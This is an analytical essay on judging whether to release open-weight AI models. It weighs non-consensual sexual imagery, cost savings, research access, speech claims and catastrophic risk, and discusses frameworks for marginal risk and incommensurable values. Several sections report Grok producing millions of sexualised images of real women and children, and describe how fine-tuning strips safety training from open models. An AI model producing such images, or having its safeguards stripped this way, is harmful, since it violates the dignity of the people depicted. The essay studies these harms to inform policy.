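# Weighing incommensurable harms and benefits when judging open AI models

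## What is being judged, and what it means to lack a common measure

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. A company that builds a large model can publish its parameters or keep them private and sell access, and this choice has very different kinds of effects. Open release saves many users money, lets researchers examine the model's inner workings, and allows people to say and make more without a company's permission. It also helps some people make sexual images of others without their consent, and it may slightly raise the chance that someone kills a very large number of people. No obvious unit measures all of these effects, so how to weigh them is as much a question for ethics and the theory of value as for computer science.

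### One release

In July 2026, Thinking Machines, an AI company led by Mira Murati, chose to publish the full weights of its first model, Inkling, on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models (Axios, *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model*, 2026). Thinking Machines' engineers had themselves used open models in the last phase of training, including one from the Chinese lab Moonshot AI. According to Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines*, the model has about a trillion parameters and accepts text, images and audio.

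Thinking Machines explained its reasoning two weeks later in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026). The company argued that people who do a job know best what AI should do in it, so they should be able to shape the model themselves. It also argued that open weights let outsiders inspect and revise the assumptions that a model's makers built in, and that without strong open models, expertise would be concentrated in a few laboratories. The opposing concern was misuse, so the company tested what Inkling knew about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Four outside organisations tested it for other dangers, including risks to children, and a fine-tuning study examined the worst the model could do after further training. The company concluded that release was unlikely to "add material risk beyond what existing open-weight models already pose".

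Inkling takes images as input. A model that also generates them adds the remaining consideration, dignitary harm, which is the wrong of treating a person as less than a person, whatever other loss it causes. In August 2026 the Chinese company SenseTime openly released a small model that both interprets and generates images, according to TechNode's *SenseTime open-sources 8B multimodal model with native 4K image output* (2026). Any open image generator raises the question of non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), a standard example of dignitary harm in which sexual images of a real person are made or shared without that person's consent.

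A developer whose model can both reason and generate images would face all of these conflicting considerations in one decision. Respect for users' autonomy favours release without restrictions, while concern for the people in the images favours keeping the image generator behind a filter that users cannot remove. The economic gains and the misuse both grow with the number of users. The small chance of mass death might count against release even if nearly everyone would use the model well.

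### What a developer gives up

A model's weights are the numbers that turn an input into an output, and anyone with a copy of them has the model. In a 2024 report, the NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, described the effects of publishing them. Users can fine-tune the model on new data, shrink it or merge it with another, for much less than the cost of training one from scratch. They can also run it on their own machines, so a hospital does not have to send patient records to anyone else. The developer cannot see what users do with the model or stop them.

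That loss is permanent. A company that sells access through an API, which lets other software send requests to a model on the company's servers, can cut off an abusive customer, but nobody can recall a downloaded file. If Hugging Face deleted its copy, users could still share theirs, and the French company Mistral released one of its models over BitTorrent, a file-sharing network that no single party controls. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, call release "one-directional" because an owner can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. Safety training offers limited protection, since further training on a small number of harmful examples can undo it. Once one skilled team has removed a model's safeguards and reposted it, people with no skill can download that version.

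An open model's size used to partly limit where it could run. The NTIA observed that large models tend to run in commercial data centres, which affects how well takedown requests work. But in October 2026 Meta published a model with 816 billion parameters, which *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) advertised as running on two desktop Macs.

Irreversibility gives a developer a reason to wait, because holding back keeps both options open. This reason is not decisive, because research that nobody did during the delay and money that users spent on more expensive services cannot be recovered either.

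Developers also have options between open and closed. A developer can host the model and let customers fine-tune it there under monitoring, give vetted researchers special access, restrict downloads to approved users, or widen access in stages. Tse and colleagues describe how security partners first tested GLM-5.3 in controlled settings, API access followed, and the weights came out only after safety evaluations. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Meta published Muse Spark Open but kept the stronger Muse Wonder to itself for security and performance reasons. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a general system of tiers, in which a model's openness would depend on demonstrated safety and on context. These middle options can reduce some benefits more than others. Access for vetted researchers, for example, may preserve much of the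 scientific gain but lose most of the gain in autonomy, because researchers must ask permission.

### Counting only what openness adds

*Two States File Lawsuits Against X and SpaceX Over Sexualized Images* (Barmann, 2026) reports that the attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon sued in November 2026 over sexualised images that Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company, had made of people, including teenagers, without their consent. Grok runs as a hosted service, so anyone judging open models, whether a developer, a regulator or a citizen, cannot attribute all of this harm to openness.

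The standard way of doing the subtraction comes from *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024), which defines marginal risk as the extent to which open models increase risk beyond closed models or existing technology such as web search. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting at Columbia University, traces the idea to an earlier policy brief. The procedure has six steps. The analyst identifies the threat and who would carry it out, then describes the risk that exists without open models and the existing defences against it. The analyst then gives evidence of the risk open models add, assesses how hard it would be to defend against the added risk, and states the assumptions and uncertainties.

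Using the procedure in early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues judged the added risk low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had such tools and defenders could use open models too. They judged it considerable for non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), because a non-expert can run a fine-tuned image model on a laptop and easily get round its guardrails, whereas Photoshop took skill. They also found the analysis incomplete in six of seven earlier studies of misuse. Their judgment on software flaws is now dated. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that a closed model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities and written working attacks without human guidance. Thinking Machines asks whether society would be safer if open models gave everyone such skills.

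The NTIA applied the same subtraction to benefits and made the test stricter. It counts an effect as marginal only if the effect is larger with open weights than with closed ones, larger than existing technology or smaller AI models would produce, and additional to what already-published weights supply. It matters that benefits and harms are treated alike. A firm that would otherwise have bought a cheap hosted service gains only the difference in price, just as a would-be abuser who could have used Grok gains only a little convenience.

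However, the baseline for judging a release changes as new models come out. OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss after concluding that it was not "substantially" more dangerous than existing models, open or closed. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* objects that this standard is a moving target, and notes that DeepSeek and Alibaba followed within weeks with models of similar capability and no comparable evaluations. Thinking Machines relied on much the same comparison for Inkling. Suppose each of thirty releases adds 2% to the risk left by the one before. Every developer could truthfully report a negligible increase, yet the total risk would rise by about 81%. Tse and colleagues warn of this compounding and advise developers to review the cumulative trend. A judge can go further and compare each release with the models available on a fixed date, as well as with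 last month's models.

Even a perfect marginal analysis would leave the decision open. An analyst might find that, over five years, a release would lead to sexual images of 4,000 more people, save firms $300 million, make 40 more safety studies possible, let two million people use a model that no company supervises, and raise the probability of an attack with mass deaths by one in ten million. These figures are invented, but even with real ones the analyst would have no way to compare the items. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework has no "mechanism for trading the marginal benefits" against the marginal risk, and that it leaves out what is lost by not releasing. More than two years later, Tse and colleagues leave the weighing to developers' judgement and expect different developers to reach different conclusions about the same model.

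### Three meanings of "incommensurable"

Philosophers have used the word "incommensurable" for several different things, and three of them lead to different decisions, so it matters which one applies to the items on such a list.

In the oldest sense, two things are incommensurable when they have no common unit. The Pythagoreans discovered that no ratio of whole numbers relates the side of a square to its diagonal, and Aristotle applied the idea to goods so different that money might not measure them both. The philosopher Ruth Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, reserves the word for this sense and explains it with two kinds of scale. A yardstick can show that one plank is a foot longer than another, and also that it is twice as long. A thermometer can show only differences, since 20°F is not twice as hot as 10°F. If no scale of either kind covers both fairness and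 pleasure, nobody can call fairness twenty units more valuable than pleasure. Dignity and savings plausibly lack a common unit too. Yet people often rank things without units, as in a list of priorities, which gives an order but doesn't measure the gaps between items. Chang warns against concluding that things can't be compared because they have no common unit.

A stronger claim is that the options cannot be ranked. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* calls two options incommensurable when neither is better and they are not equally good. Joseph Raz's example is a choice between a career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. Making the legal career slightly better would not settle the choice. Philosophers disagree about whether such options are incomparable, meaning that no positive value relation holds between them, or "on a par", Chang's name for a fourth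 relation besides better, worse and equal.

James Griffin used the same word for something close to the opposite, trumping, where the ranking is not in doubt. In his definition, one value trumps another if any amount of it, however small, is worth more than any amount of the other, however large. Chang illustrates this by comparing the use of one's limbs with eating chocolate. Griffin also described a milder version, discontinuity, in which the higher value outranks every amount of the lower only when there is enough of it.

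Suppose releasing a model will save small firms a good deal of money and lead to some non-consensual intimate imagery. If the two effects merely have no common unit, a judge may still find release clearly better or clearly worse. If release and restraint are incommensurable in the Stanford Encyclopedia's sense, they have no ranking, and the judge needs some other way to choose. If freedom from such images trumps savings, the model stays closed however large the savings grow. It is clearest to reserve "incommensurable" for options that have no ranking, and to say "no common unit" when only a shared unit is missing.

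Some comparisons are hard only because facts are missing. The NTIA pointed out that most research examines models already in circulation, so the evidence that would justify restricting a model may not appear until after its release. Better evidence can supply those facts, but it cannot rank two options that have no ranking. The judge also has to say in what respect one option is better, because a release may be better for science and worse for public safety.

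### Several values, one decision

Discussions of incommensurability usually start from value pluralism, the view that there are several basic values that can't be reduced to one. Jeremy Bentham held instead that every value reduces to pleasure, so that a painting's beauty, for example, is nothing more than the pleasure it gives viewers. Chang reports that most philosophers find this implausible. Release decisions give some reason to agree, since it is hard to believe that the wrong done to a woman in a faked sexual image differs only in quantity from a start-up's computing bill.

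Isaiah Berlin, the historian of ideas, applied pluralism to politics. He argued that basic values such as justice and mercy, or happiness and knowledge, cannot all be fully realised together, so a political programme built around one of them will sacrifice others. Berlin called such values incommensurable, but he was describing incompatibility, where having more of one means having less of another. Complete freedom to modify a model, for example, includes the freedom to remove whatever stops it from making sexual images of real people. In *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, hopes for less conflict between values. He treats individual empowerment as the source of prosperity and a balance of power as the foundation of safety, so that liberty and safety largely arrive together. Meta's decision to keep Muse Wonder closed, partly on security grounds, suggests that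 the two sometimes conflict.

None of this shows that the options can't be ranked. Suppose an open model would help rural clinics read X-rays, and its only drawback was that it wrote clumsy verse. Health and beauty are different values with no common unit, but nobody would hesitate to release the model. Options can also be ranked when the values involved are incompatible. Someone who learns of a spouse's affair gains knowledge but loses happiness, and may still be plainly better off knowing. Pluralism does help explain why a correct decision can still involve a real loss. Cheaper software for other people doesn't help the woman in the image, and she may have a complaint even if the release was best overall.

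### The questions a judge must answer

The order of the questions matters because an early answer can make a later question pointless. For example, if a right forbids trading a harm for a benefit, there is no need to work out how much benefit would offset the harm.

1. How grave a wrong is NCII, and how much of it do open models add?
2. What do open models add in money saved, research done, and freedom to speak and to act?
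3. How likely is an open model to contribute to mass deaths, and how should a judge treat so small a chance?
4. Which of these effects involve rights that limit what one may trade for a greater good?
5. Where rights permit trading, can small gains to very many people outweigh grave losses to a few?
6. Can a single scale, such as money or welfare, be fair to every effect?
7. If no single scale can, how might a judge weigh on several at once?
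8. What should the judge do when no option comes out best?
9. Who should decide, and which side has to prove its case?

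## Sexual images made without consent: the harm and how much open models add

Most adults decide who sees them naked or in a sexual situation. Making a sexual image of a real person without her consent takes that decision from her, and this loss of sexual autonomy is the central wrong. The victim is nearly always a woman or a girl. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) labelled about 2,080 downloadable models built to depict real people and found that 96% of the people depicted were women. Most victims could not have protected themselves by being careful. The images often show people who have never shared a nude picture online, according to *Societal Risks and Well-Being*, a chapter of NTIA's 2024 report.

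The humiliation comes from other people seeing the image, and the abuser often chooses who they are. The Guardian reported that users of the social network X replied to women's selfies by asking Grok to remove the women's clothing, so the result could appear in front of the people for whom a woman had posted her picture. A label saying that the image is fake can correct a false belief about what she did, but this helps only a little because viewers have still seen her in a way she never agreed to.

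The fear also affects people who have never had such an image made of them. The NTIA describes a burden on women and teenagers who want to take part in online life, and warns that the images can discredit women who are leaders, journalists or human rights defenders. British authorities have urged parents to keep pictures of their children off social media or share them only with private groups, according to the news report *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026* (2026). This advice may be sensible, but it puts the burden of protection on the potential victims.

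Offenders train models on photographs of past child sexual abuse and then make new images of the same victims, according to *Harm without limits* (2026) by the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material and has it removed. IWF analysts can sometimes tell that an image is synthetic only because they know the child and know that the scene never happened.

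Researchers have better evidence on how common the images are than on what they do to people. Hawkins and colleagues cite a survey in which 15% of American high school students had heard of a sexual deepfake of someone connected with their school, and another in which 13% of British teenagers had experienced a sexually explicit deepfake, which may include merely seeing one. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) lists psychological, financial and reputational harm, citing earlier research that includes a cross-country study of digitally altered imagery. None of these figures measures how long the distress lasts or how many women leave a job or a school because of it.

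### If the victim never finds out

Suppose a man makes a sexual image of a colleague without her consent, keeps it on his own computer, shows it to nobody and deletes it a year later. She never learns of it, and nothing in her life changes. If only experiences can make a life go worse, she has lost nothing, and the only objection to what he did is that the file might have leaked. Many people would still say that he wronged her, as they would of a man who secretly watches her undress and is never caught. Both men ignored her claim to decide whether they could do these things.

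Unlike the man at the wall, the man at the computer learns nothing true about her. He might say that he is closer to someone who merely imagines her, and few people think a private fantasy wrongs anybody. But an image exists outside his head, where other people can find it and copy it, and a realistic one passes for a record of something she did. These risks explain why making the image is reckless better than they explain why she is wronged if nobody else ever sees it. The case that she is still wronged rests on the judgement that he has used a particular person as raw material for a lifelike sexual object, knowing or not caring that she would refuse. That seems to be a dignitary harm, though a smaller and less certain one than circulating the image.

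The law has also been unsettled on whether to prohibit sexual images that are kept private. Britain's Online Safety Act prohibited sharing sexual deepfakes, and critics objected that it did not prohibit making them. The government later said it would criminalise creation too, according to Hawkins and colleagues. The IWF reports that a US district court ruled that the Constitution may protect purely private possession of AI-generated child sexual abuse material, though not its production.

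People can run an open model on a machine that nobody else sees. It therefore matters more for open models than for hosted ones whether a sexual image made without consent wrongs the person depicted even if only its maker sees it. If it does, many more people are wronged than suffer distress. An evaluator who is unsure can at least count the people depicted separately from those who suffer distress.

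### Which open models people use

For legal and ethical reasons, researchers cannot search directly for this material to measure how much of it open models produce. Kamachee and colleagues (December 2025, revised 2026) instead measured sexual content in general and assumed that the amount of abuse roughly follows it.

They started with ten families of general-purpose open video models, each with more than 10,000 downloads in the previous month on Hugging Face. They then looked through more than 50 websites, apps and online groups for places where a search returns a usable count. They chose six Reddit forums, three of them for sexual content, along with Civitai, a large site for sharing image and video models, and an archive of Civitai's models. For each family, they divided its share of the sexual results by its share of the ordinary results. A ratio above 1 means that a family turns up in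 sexual content more than expected from its general popularity.

Wan 2.x, from the Chinese company Alibaba, accounted for 40% of the sexual results on Reddit and 16% of the ordinary ones, a ratio of about 2.5. Its ratio was 1.5 among models on Civitai and the archive, and barely above 1 among videos on Civitai, where it dominated both categories. Stable Video Diffusion had a ratio of 1.9 on Reddit but 0.9 on Civitai and the archive. Kamachee and colleagues also name HunyuanVideo and LTX-Video as disproportionately used for sexual content, but each has a ratio above 1 on only one of the three measures. LTX-Video's ratio ranges from 0.04 on Reddit to 2.33 among the Civitai and archive models. There is therefore good evidence that a few families dominate, but the ranking of the less popular ones depends heavily on which measure is used.

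Their comparison of three generations of Stable Diffusion, an open image model from Stability AI, is more directly relevant to what a developer can change. The company trained the first version, released in August 2022, on loosely curated web data that included pornography and some child sexual abuse material. It filtered adult content out of the training data for version 2, released that November. After users complained, it appears to have resumed training on sexual content for SDXL, released in July 2023, although the SDXL technical report gives no details. The table shows how many models based on each generation carried a sexual tag on Civitai. The last column is the count divided by the ratio.

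| Generation | Adult content in training data | Models tagged as sexual | Ratio of sexual to other models | Other models (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.x | Yes | 37,075 | 0.49 | 76,000 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.x | Filtered out | 186 | 0.20 | 900 |
| SDXL | Apparently yes | 19,015 | 0.69 | 28,000 |

Kamachee and colleagues see a strong association between filtering and reduced sexual use, but allow that changes in architecture or users' preferences may have contributed. The last column gives another reason for caution, because version 2 had about 200 times fewer sexual models than version 1 but also about 80 times fewer models of every other kind. Much of the fall occurred because few people built on version 2 for any purpose. Relative to ordinary use, sexual use still fell by about 60%, which is a large drop.

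The filter may have caused some of that unpopularity. Reddit users complained that version 2 handled celebrities, artists and sexual content poorly, and one wrote that its weakness at sexual content had driven people away. If so, filtering also reduced some legitimate use. The comparison is good evidence that a developer can keep its own model from becoming a popular tool for sexual images. It cannot show that fewer people became victims, because those who left version 2 could go on using version 1.

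The proxy is also weak because sexual content includes cartoons, invented people and adults who agreed to appear. Kamachee and colleagues acknowledge the problem of cartoons, though they found no sign that the video models they studied were made disproportionately for them. Hand-labelled data from Hawkins and colleagues suggests that the link between sexual content and real people may be loose. Among 10,991 variants of Stable Diffusion, 411 had openly sexual titles and 810 depicted identifiable people, but only 127 fell into both groups. The real overlap is probably larger, because the hosting sites' rules gave uploaders a reason to hide what a model was for.

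### What developers report

Kamachee and colleagues also checked what the developers of the ten video families had published about preventing this misuse. They looked for filtering of training data, safeguards added after training, tests of what the model could produce, staged release, and any mention of such imagery in the licence. No developer mentioned safeguards added after training or a staged release. Five licences prohibited non-consensual imagery, but such a ban is almost impossible to enforce once people have the weights. Only the technical report for Cosmos described testing for sexual content, and no developer reported testing a model that had been deliberately retrained to produce such images. The documents for LTX-Video, SeedVR2 and Mochi 1 covered none of the five points.

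The researchers wrote to all ten developers, and only the team behind CogVideoX replied. It said that it had filtered its data and run some tests, but gave no details of either. The other nine may still have taken precautions, and the researchers may have missed some because they read only reports in English. But a developer's published claim to have filtered its data may not mean much. Alibaba's report has one sentence on filtering sexual material from Wan's training data, and Wan became the most popular of the ten models for making such material.

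Better safeguards exist, though none is complete. Kamachee and colleagues describe a method that removes a model's ability to make sexual images. The removal withstood up to 2,500 steps of retraining, and the model could still learn from harmless pictures. A determined expert could probably still get past it. But many of the people who make these images are teenagers with little skill, and a modest obstacle may stop a good number of them. Some of the harm that open image models add therefore comes from how developers prepare them for release, and anyone judging these models should not attribute all of it to openness.

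### Counting models, images and reports

Hawkins and colleagues found 34,439 models on Civitai that uploaders had tagged as depicting a celebrity, with almost 15 million downloads between November 2022 and the end of 2024. Uploaders applied the tag loosely, since one of the people depicted had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. About 15% of the models also had a suggestive tag and fewer than 1% an explicit one, but the site bans sexual depictions of real people, so those tags are a poor guide to how the models were used. The download count doesn't measure how many images people made, since someone might download a model and never run it, or use it to make thousands of images.

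The same data come closest to showing what a single open release added. Uploads of models depicting real people jumped in August 2024, when Black Forest Labs released Flux, an open image model. By December, 44% of the small add-on models for Flux that users uploaded to Civitai depicted identifiable people. Uploads had been rising before Flux arrived, so the release does not explain all of the growth, but the jump suggests that a better open model can add to the problem even when older ones are freely available.

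The add-ons later proved hard to remove. Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025, under pressure from new regulations and payment companies. Kamachee and colleagues report that users then saved more than 5,000 of these models and uploaded them to Hugging Face, where some stayed up for nearly five months despite repeated takedown requests.

The IWF, a charity, regularly counts AI-generated sexual images of children. Its *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* reports 4,586 realistic AI-generated images in 2025, about 1% of all the abuse images the charity acted on that year. The number of videos grew much faster, from 13 in 2024 to 3,443 in 2025, according to the IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026). In the first half of 2026, the IWF assessed another 6,310 images as illegal, 38% more than in the whole of 2025 and nearly three times as many per month.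 The 2025 totals cover material that analysts could not distinguish from photographs or real footage. The IWF counts cartoons and other unrealistic material separately.

Children's own reports are another measure. Report Remove, a British service that helps under-18s block sexual images of themselves, received 420 reports of faked or altered images in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025. These include images that someone edited without AI, according to CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*.

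### Grok and the case against openness

In 2024 the NTIA concluded that open models increased the marginal risk of non-consensual imagery. It said that open models generated most of this material, but noted that the sexual images of Taylor Swift that spread early that year came from a closed model. About two years later, a closed system produced such images on a much larger scale.

In late December 2025, X users began using Grok's new image-editing feature to undress women and children in pictures. The New York Times (2026) found that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, and conservatively estimated that 1.8 million of them were sexualised images of women. Its journalists ran two AI models over 525,000 images, one to find women and the other to find sexual content, and checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, used an AI tool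 to classify a random sample of 20,000 images from an overlapping eleven-day period. It classed 65% as sexualised and estimated that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in that period, including about 23,000 of children.

Neither total is a count of victims. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* notes that the Center did not look at users' prompts, so its estimate mixes altered photographs of real people with images of invented ones. The Guardian reports that a researcher at Trinity College Dublin examined about 500 posts and found that nearly three-quarters were requests for non-consensual images of real women or minors. That sample is too small, and its selection too uncertain, to apply the fraction to millions of images, but the finding makes it hard to believe that most of the sexualised images showed invented people.

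The episode shows that keeping a model closed does not by itself prevent this abuse, because a hosted service's safety depends on its operator. Kamachee and colleagues contrast Stable Diffusion with DALL-E 2, a closed image model from 2022. OpenAI filtered DALL-E 2's training data, blocked explicit requests and celebrities' names, and suspended suspicious accounts. Kamachee and colleagues knew of no evidence that anyone had used it at scale to make sexual images of particular people. Grok's operator had deliberately allowed sexual content in its video generator even before the winter. In November 2025 that generator already accounted for about an eighth of the sexual results in the Reddit sample.

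Grok's availability also lowers the harm that open models add, at least for some users and for some time. Someone who wanted a picture of an acquaintance in a bikini in the first week of January did not need an open model, because Grok was free and easier to use. Many Grok images were of that kind. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) found people in minimal clothing in 53% of more than 20,000 images. But an open model retrained on a particular woman can produce far more explicit images of her, in private, with no operator able to refuse, so an image from such a model and a Grok image should not be counted as equally harmful.

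A closed service's failure is a poor baseline for judging an open model when the operator can be made to correct it. On 9 January the company limited the editing of existing images to paying users, and five days later X restricted Grok's ability to undress real people. Governments could investigate the operator, and Virginia and Oregon could later sue. A developer releasing an open image generator in early January might have argued that it added little to what Grok already allowed. If X's restrictions worked, that would have been true for only about two weeks, but the released weights would have remained available indefinitely.

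So the NTIA's conclusion is too broad. Open image and video generators add a good deal of harm compared with well-guarded hosted services, but less compared with poorly guarded ones. A new release adds more harm if its images are more realistic, easier to produce or easier to tailor to one person than those from existing open models. A model such as Inkling, which cannot generate images, adds very little.

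### What the counts leave out

If harm is measured by the number of images, a thousand pictures of one girl count as worse than one picture each of nine hundred girls. The IWF warns that the same child may appear many times in its data and that some creators make large sets of a single child, so its totals can rise faster or more slowly than the number of victims. The IWF sorts images by severity, sex and age, but not by whether an open or a closed model made them, so its totals can't show how much open models add to the harm. The totals also cover only children, whereas most of the people in the models that Hawkins and colleagues examined were adult women.

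Reports measure harm to victims more directly, but they depend on a victim knowing about the image and being willing to tell someone. A campaign in schools could double the number of reports without any change in abuse. One report can also concern many files. The IWF received 491 reports containing realistic AI-generated abuse material in 2025, according to The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026), and identified 8,029 such images and videos that year.

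Researchers could count Grok's images because Grok posted them publicly. Even on X, they see only part of the problem. Marsh, in *Sexualized images on X*, says that it extends well beyond Grok and that the company blocked research by his organisation, AlgorithmWatch. Many images made with open models never leave the home computer that made them, so researchers may have nothing to observe. This biases the comparison with Grok, a closed system whose images are easy to find. None of these totals includes the women who took down their photographs, or decided against standing for office, before anyone had made an image of them.

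## Economic and scientific gains, free speech and autonomy

The financial benefit of open models is the easiest to count, but the best-known estimate mostly measures savings that users could have made and did not. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) puts these missed savings at $24.8 billion for 2025. It uses prices and usage data from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to hundreds of open and closed models. OpenRouter handles just under 1% of the market. In the summer of 2025, closed models on the service cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens (a token is roughly a word), and open models cost $0.23. Competition explains much of the difference, because any company with enough computers can host an open model. Sixteen companies offered DeepSeek-V3, while only OpenAI and its partner Microsoft sold GPT-5.

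For each week and each closed model, the two economists looked for an open model that cost less and scored higher on a standard test, then calculated what customers would have saved by switching. Alibaba's Qwen 235B, for example, beat OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on graduate-level science questions and on coding at about a tenth of the price, but customers used GPT-4.1 far more. Switching everyone who had a better and cheaper option would have cut total spending by about 70%. Applying that percentage to a market of $35.1 billion gives the headline figure. Other assumptions give figures from $20.1 billion to $48.3 billion.

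The estimate's main weakness is that customers care about more than price and test scores. In *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?*, Eastwood reports Nagle's own caution that the estimate leaves out switching costs, which can be high for a firm that has built its software around one closed model. Some firms also have legal or security reasons to stay with a closed model.

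Nagle and Yue's second calculation is more useful for judging a release. They estimated that if open models had not existed, the people who used them would have paid $350 million to $1.23 billion a year for the cheapest closed models of equal or better quality. This is closer to a marginal benefit because it subtracts what closed models, including the cheap ones already on sale, would have supplied anyway.

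Even so, the estimate is probably too low, because it omits models that people run on their own machines and assumes that closed companies would charge the same prices without open competitors. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) finds that closed competitors measurably cut prices after each major open release, so people who never use an open model may save money too. Use of open models has also grown. Nagle and Yue found that open models handled about 20% of OpenRouter's tokens in 2025, while *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models* (Tunguz, 2026), an investor's tabulation, gives 69% for one week in 2026. The two shares are not strictly comparable, because Tunguz counted only tokens that OpenRouter attributes to named models.

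*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) gives a newer estimate, using a mathematical model of how customers choose between AI systems. It calculates what developers gained as the best open models closed about half of their gap in capability with the best closed ones. The gain is worth 18% or 49% of the market's annual revenue, depending on which of two coefficients is used to convert customers' preferences into money. If those percentages held in a $35.1 billion market, the gain would be about $6 billion or $17 billion. In the same calculation, closed companies' investments lose value faster, so part of what users gain is revenue that these companies lose, and the companies may have less reason to train the next model. Artzi, in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, adds that open models may be cheap partly because their makers trained them on closed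 models' outputs or, in China, received state support, either of which would mean that others paid part of the cost.

The same saving matters more to some users than to others. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) cites one developer's estimate that an hour of AI-assisted coding costs about $10 on a leading American model and less than 50 cents on DeepSeek, a difference of more than $9,500 over a thousand hours. A large company would hardly notice that sum, but it could determine whether someone working alone can do a project at all. The benefit to that person is the project itself, which may be worth much more than the saving. *What is Generative AI Worth?* shows how widely people differ in the value they place on AI. It asked American adults in March 2026 how much they would need to be paid to give up AI chatbots for a month, and the average was $124.50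 but the median only $11.40.

### Experiments that need the weights

Researchers can learn a lot about a model by sending it questions. But some experiments require changing the model's weights or observing its internal computations as it runs, and ordinary hosted services do not allow this.

One such line of research tests whether a developer can permanently keep dangerous knowledge out of a model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that several teams greatly reduced models' knowledge of biological risks by removing text on the subject before training. One team's filter used less than 1% as much computing power as training, but it also discarded many harmless documents. The evidence so far suggests that removing a whole scientific field makes a model more resistant to later tampering, while removing toxic language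 does not. However, another team found filtering ineffective for OpenAI's gpt-oss. To find out whether the knowledge stays out, someone has to try to restore it by retraining the finished model.

Researchers have also found that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's safeguards. A hospital that adapts a model to its own notes could therefore make it less safe without meaning to. Yet some of the evidence comes from closed models, because several studies of tampering used the fine-tuning services that companies sell for them.

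The third example is DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model whose weights came out in January 2025. Casper and colleagues say the release made independent safety research possible on a model close to the best of its time. They cite work by Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside models, and by an academic team. Neither needed DeepSeek's permission, which matters most when a result might embarrass the developer.

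Studies of how to stop people from removing safeguards from open models are valuable largely because developers release such models. Anyone weighing the harm of tampering against the benefit of this research should recognize that the research mainly reduces that harm. Research on how models reason is different, since it can also make closed models safer.

Counting papers would miss most of the scientific value of open models. A single finding about filtering could change how every developer prepares its training data, while hundreds of papers might use an open model only because it was cheap. A failed replication counts as one more paper, though it may save other researchers years. Downloaded models have a clear advantage for replication because, as *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) points out, a hosted model can change without notice, whereas a local copy stays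 the same. But Tse and colleagues concede that nobody can repeat the training itself without the data and code, which developers often withhold.

The cost of equipment limits who benefits from open models. Solaiman and colleagues calculate that running Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model locally required at least $200,000 of processors, not counting servers. A university without that money might learn more from access to the weights on a developer's own machines.

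### Whether publishing weights is speech

A developer that publishes a model's weights tells other engineers something about how to build a model. They can study the weights and reply by publishing a modified version. On this view, releasing weights is a form of expression, and a government that forbids it is censoring the developer.

American courts have disagreed about how far this reasoning applies to computer code. The Third Circuit's *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026) reviews the main cases. The earliest concerned Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish an encryption algorithm when export rules required a licence first. In 1999 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, sided with him, reasoning that cryptographers use source code, the text that programmers write and read, to explain ideas to one another. It gave no opinion on object code,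 which only machines are meant to read. The court later withdrew its opinion to rehear the case, but the rehearing never took place, so the decision is not binding.

In *Junger v. Daley* (2000) another professor challenged the same rules, and the Sixth Circuit went further, holding that the First Amendment protects source code in general. It compared code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. It did not decide whether the export rules were constitutional. A year later, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, the Second Circuit accepted that both source and object code could be speech when one programmer shares them with another, but it upheld a ban on distributing software that unlocked DVDs because the ban targeted what the software did.

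Defense Distributed publishes files for making guns on a 3D printer, and New Jersey made it a crime to give such files to residents without a manufacturer's licence. The company argued that all code is speech, but the Third Circuit disagreed in February 2026. The judges reasoned that a musical score has no use apart from music, while code can carry out a task without expressing anything. Whether the First Amendment covers code therefore depends on what kind of code it is, who is communicating with whom, and for what purpose. The company lost because it never explained in its complaint what its files expressed. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) suggests the ruling could still help technology companies, since the court accepted that some code is covered.

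Defense Distributed and Second Amendment Foundation (2026) have asked the Supreme Court to decide whether communicative code needs any further sign of expressiveness to qualify. They filed the petition in August 2026 (U.S. Supreme Court docket, *Defense Distributed v. Davenport*, 2026), and the justices may not take the case.

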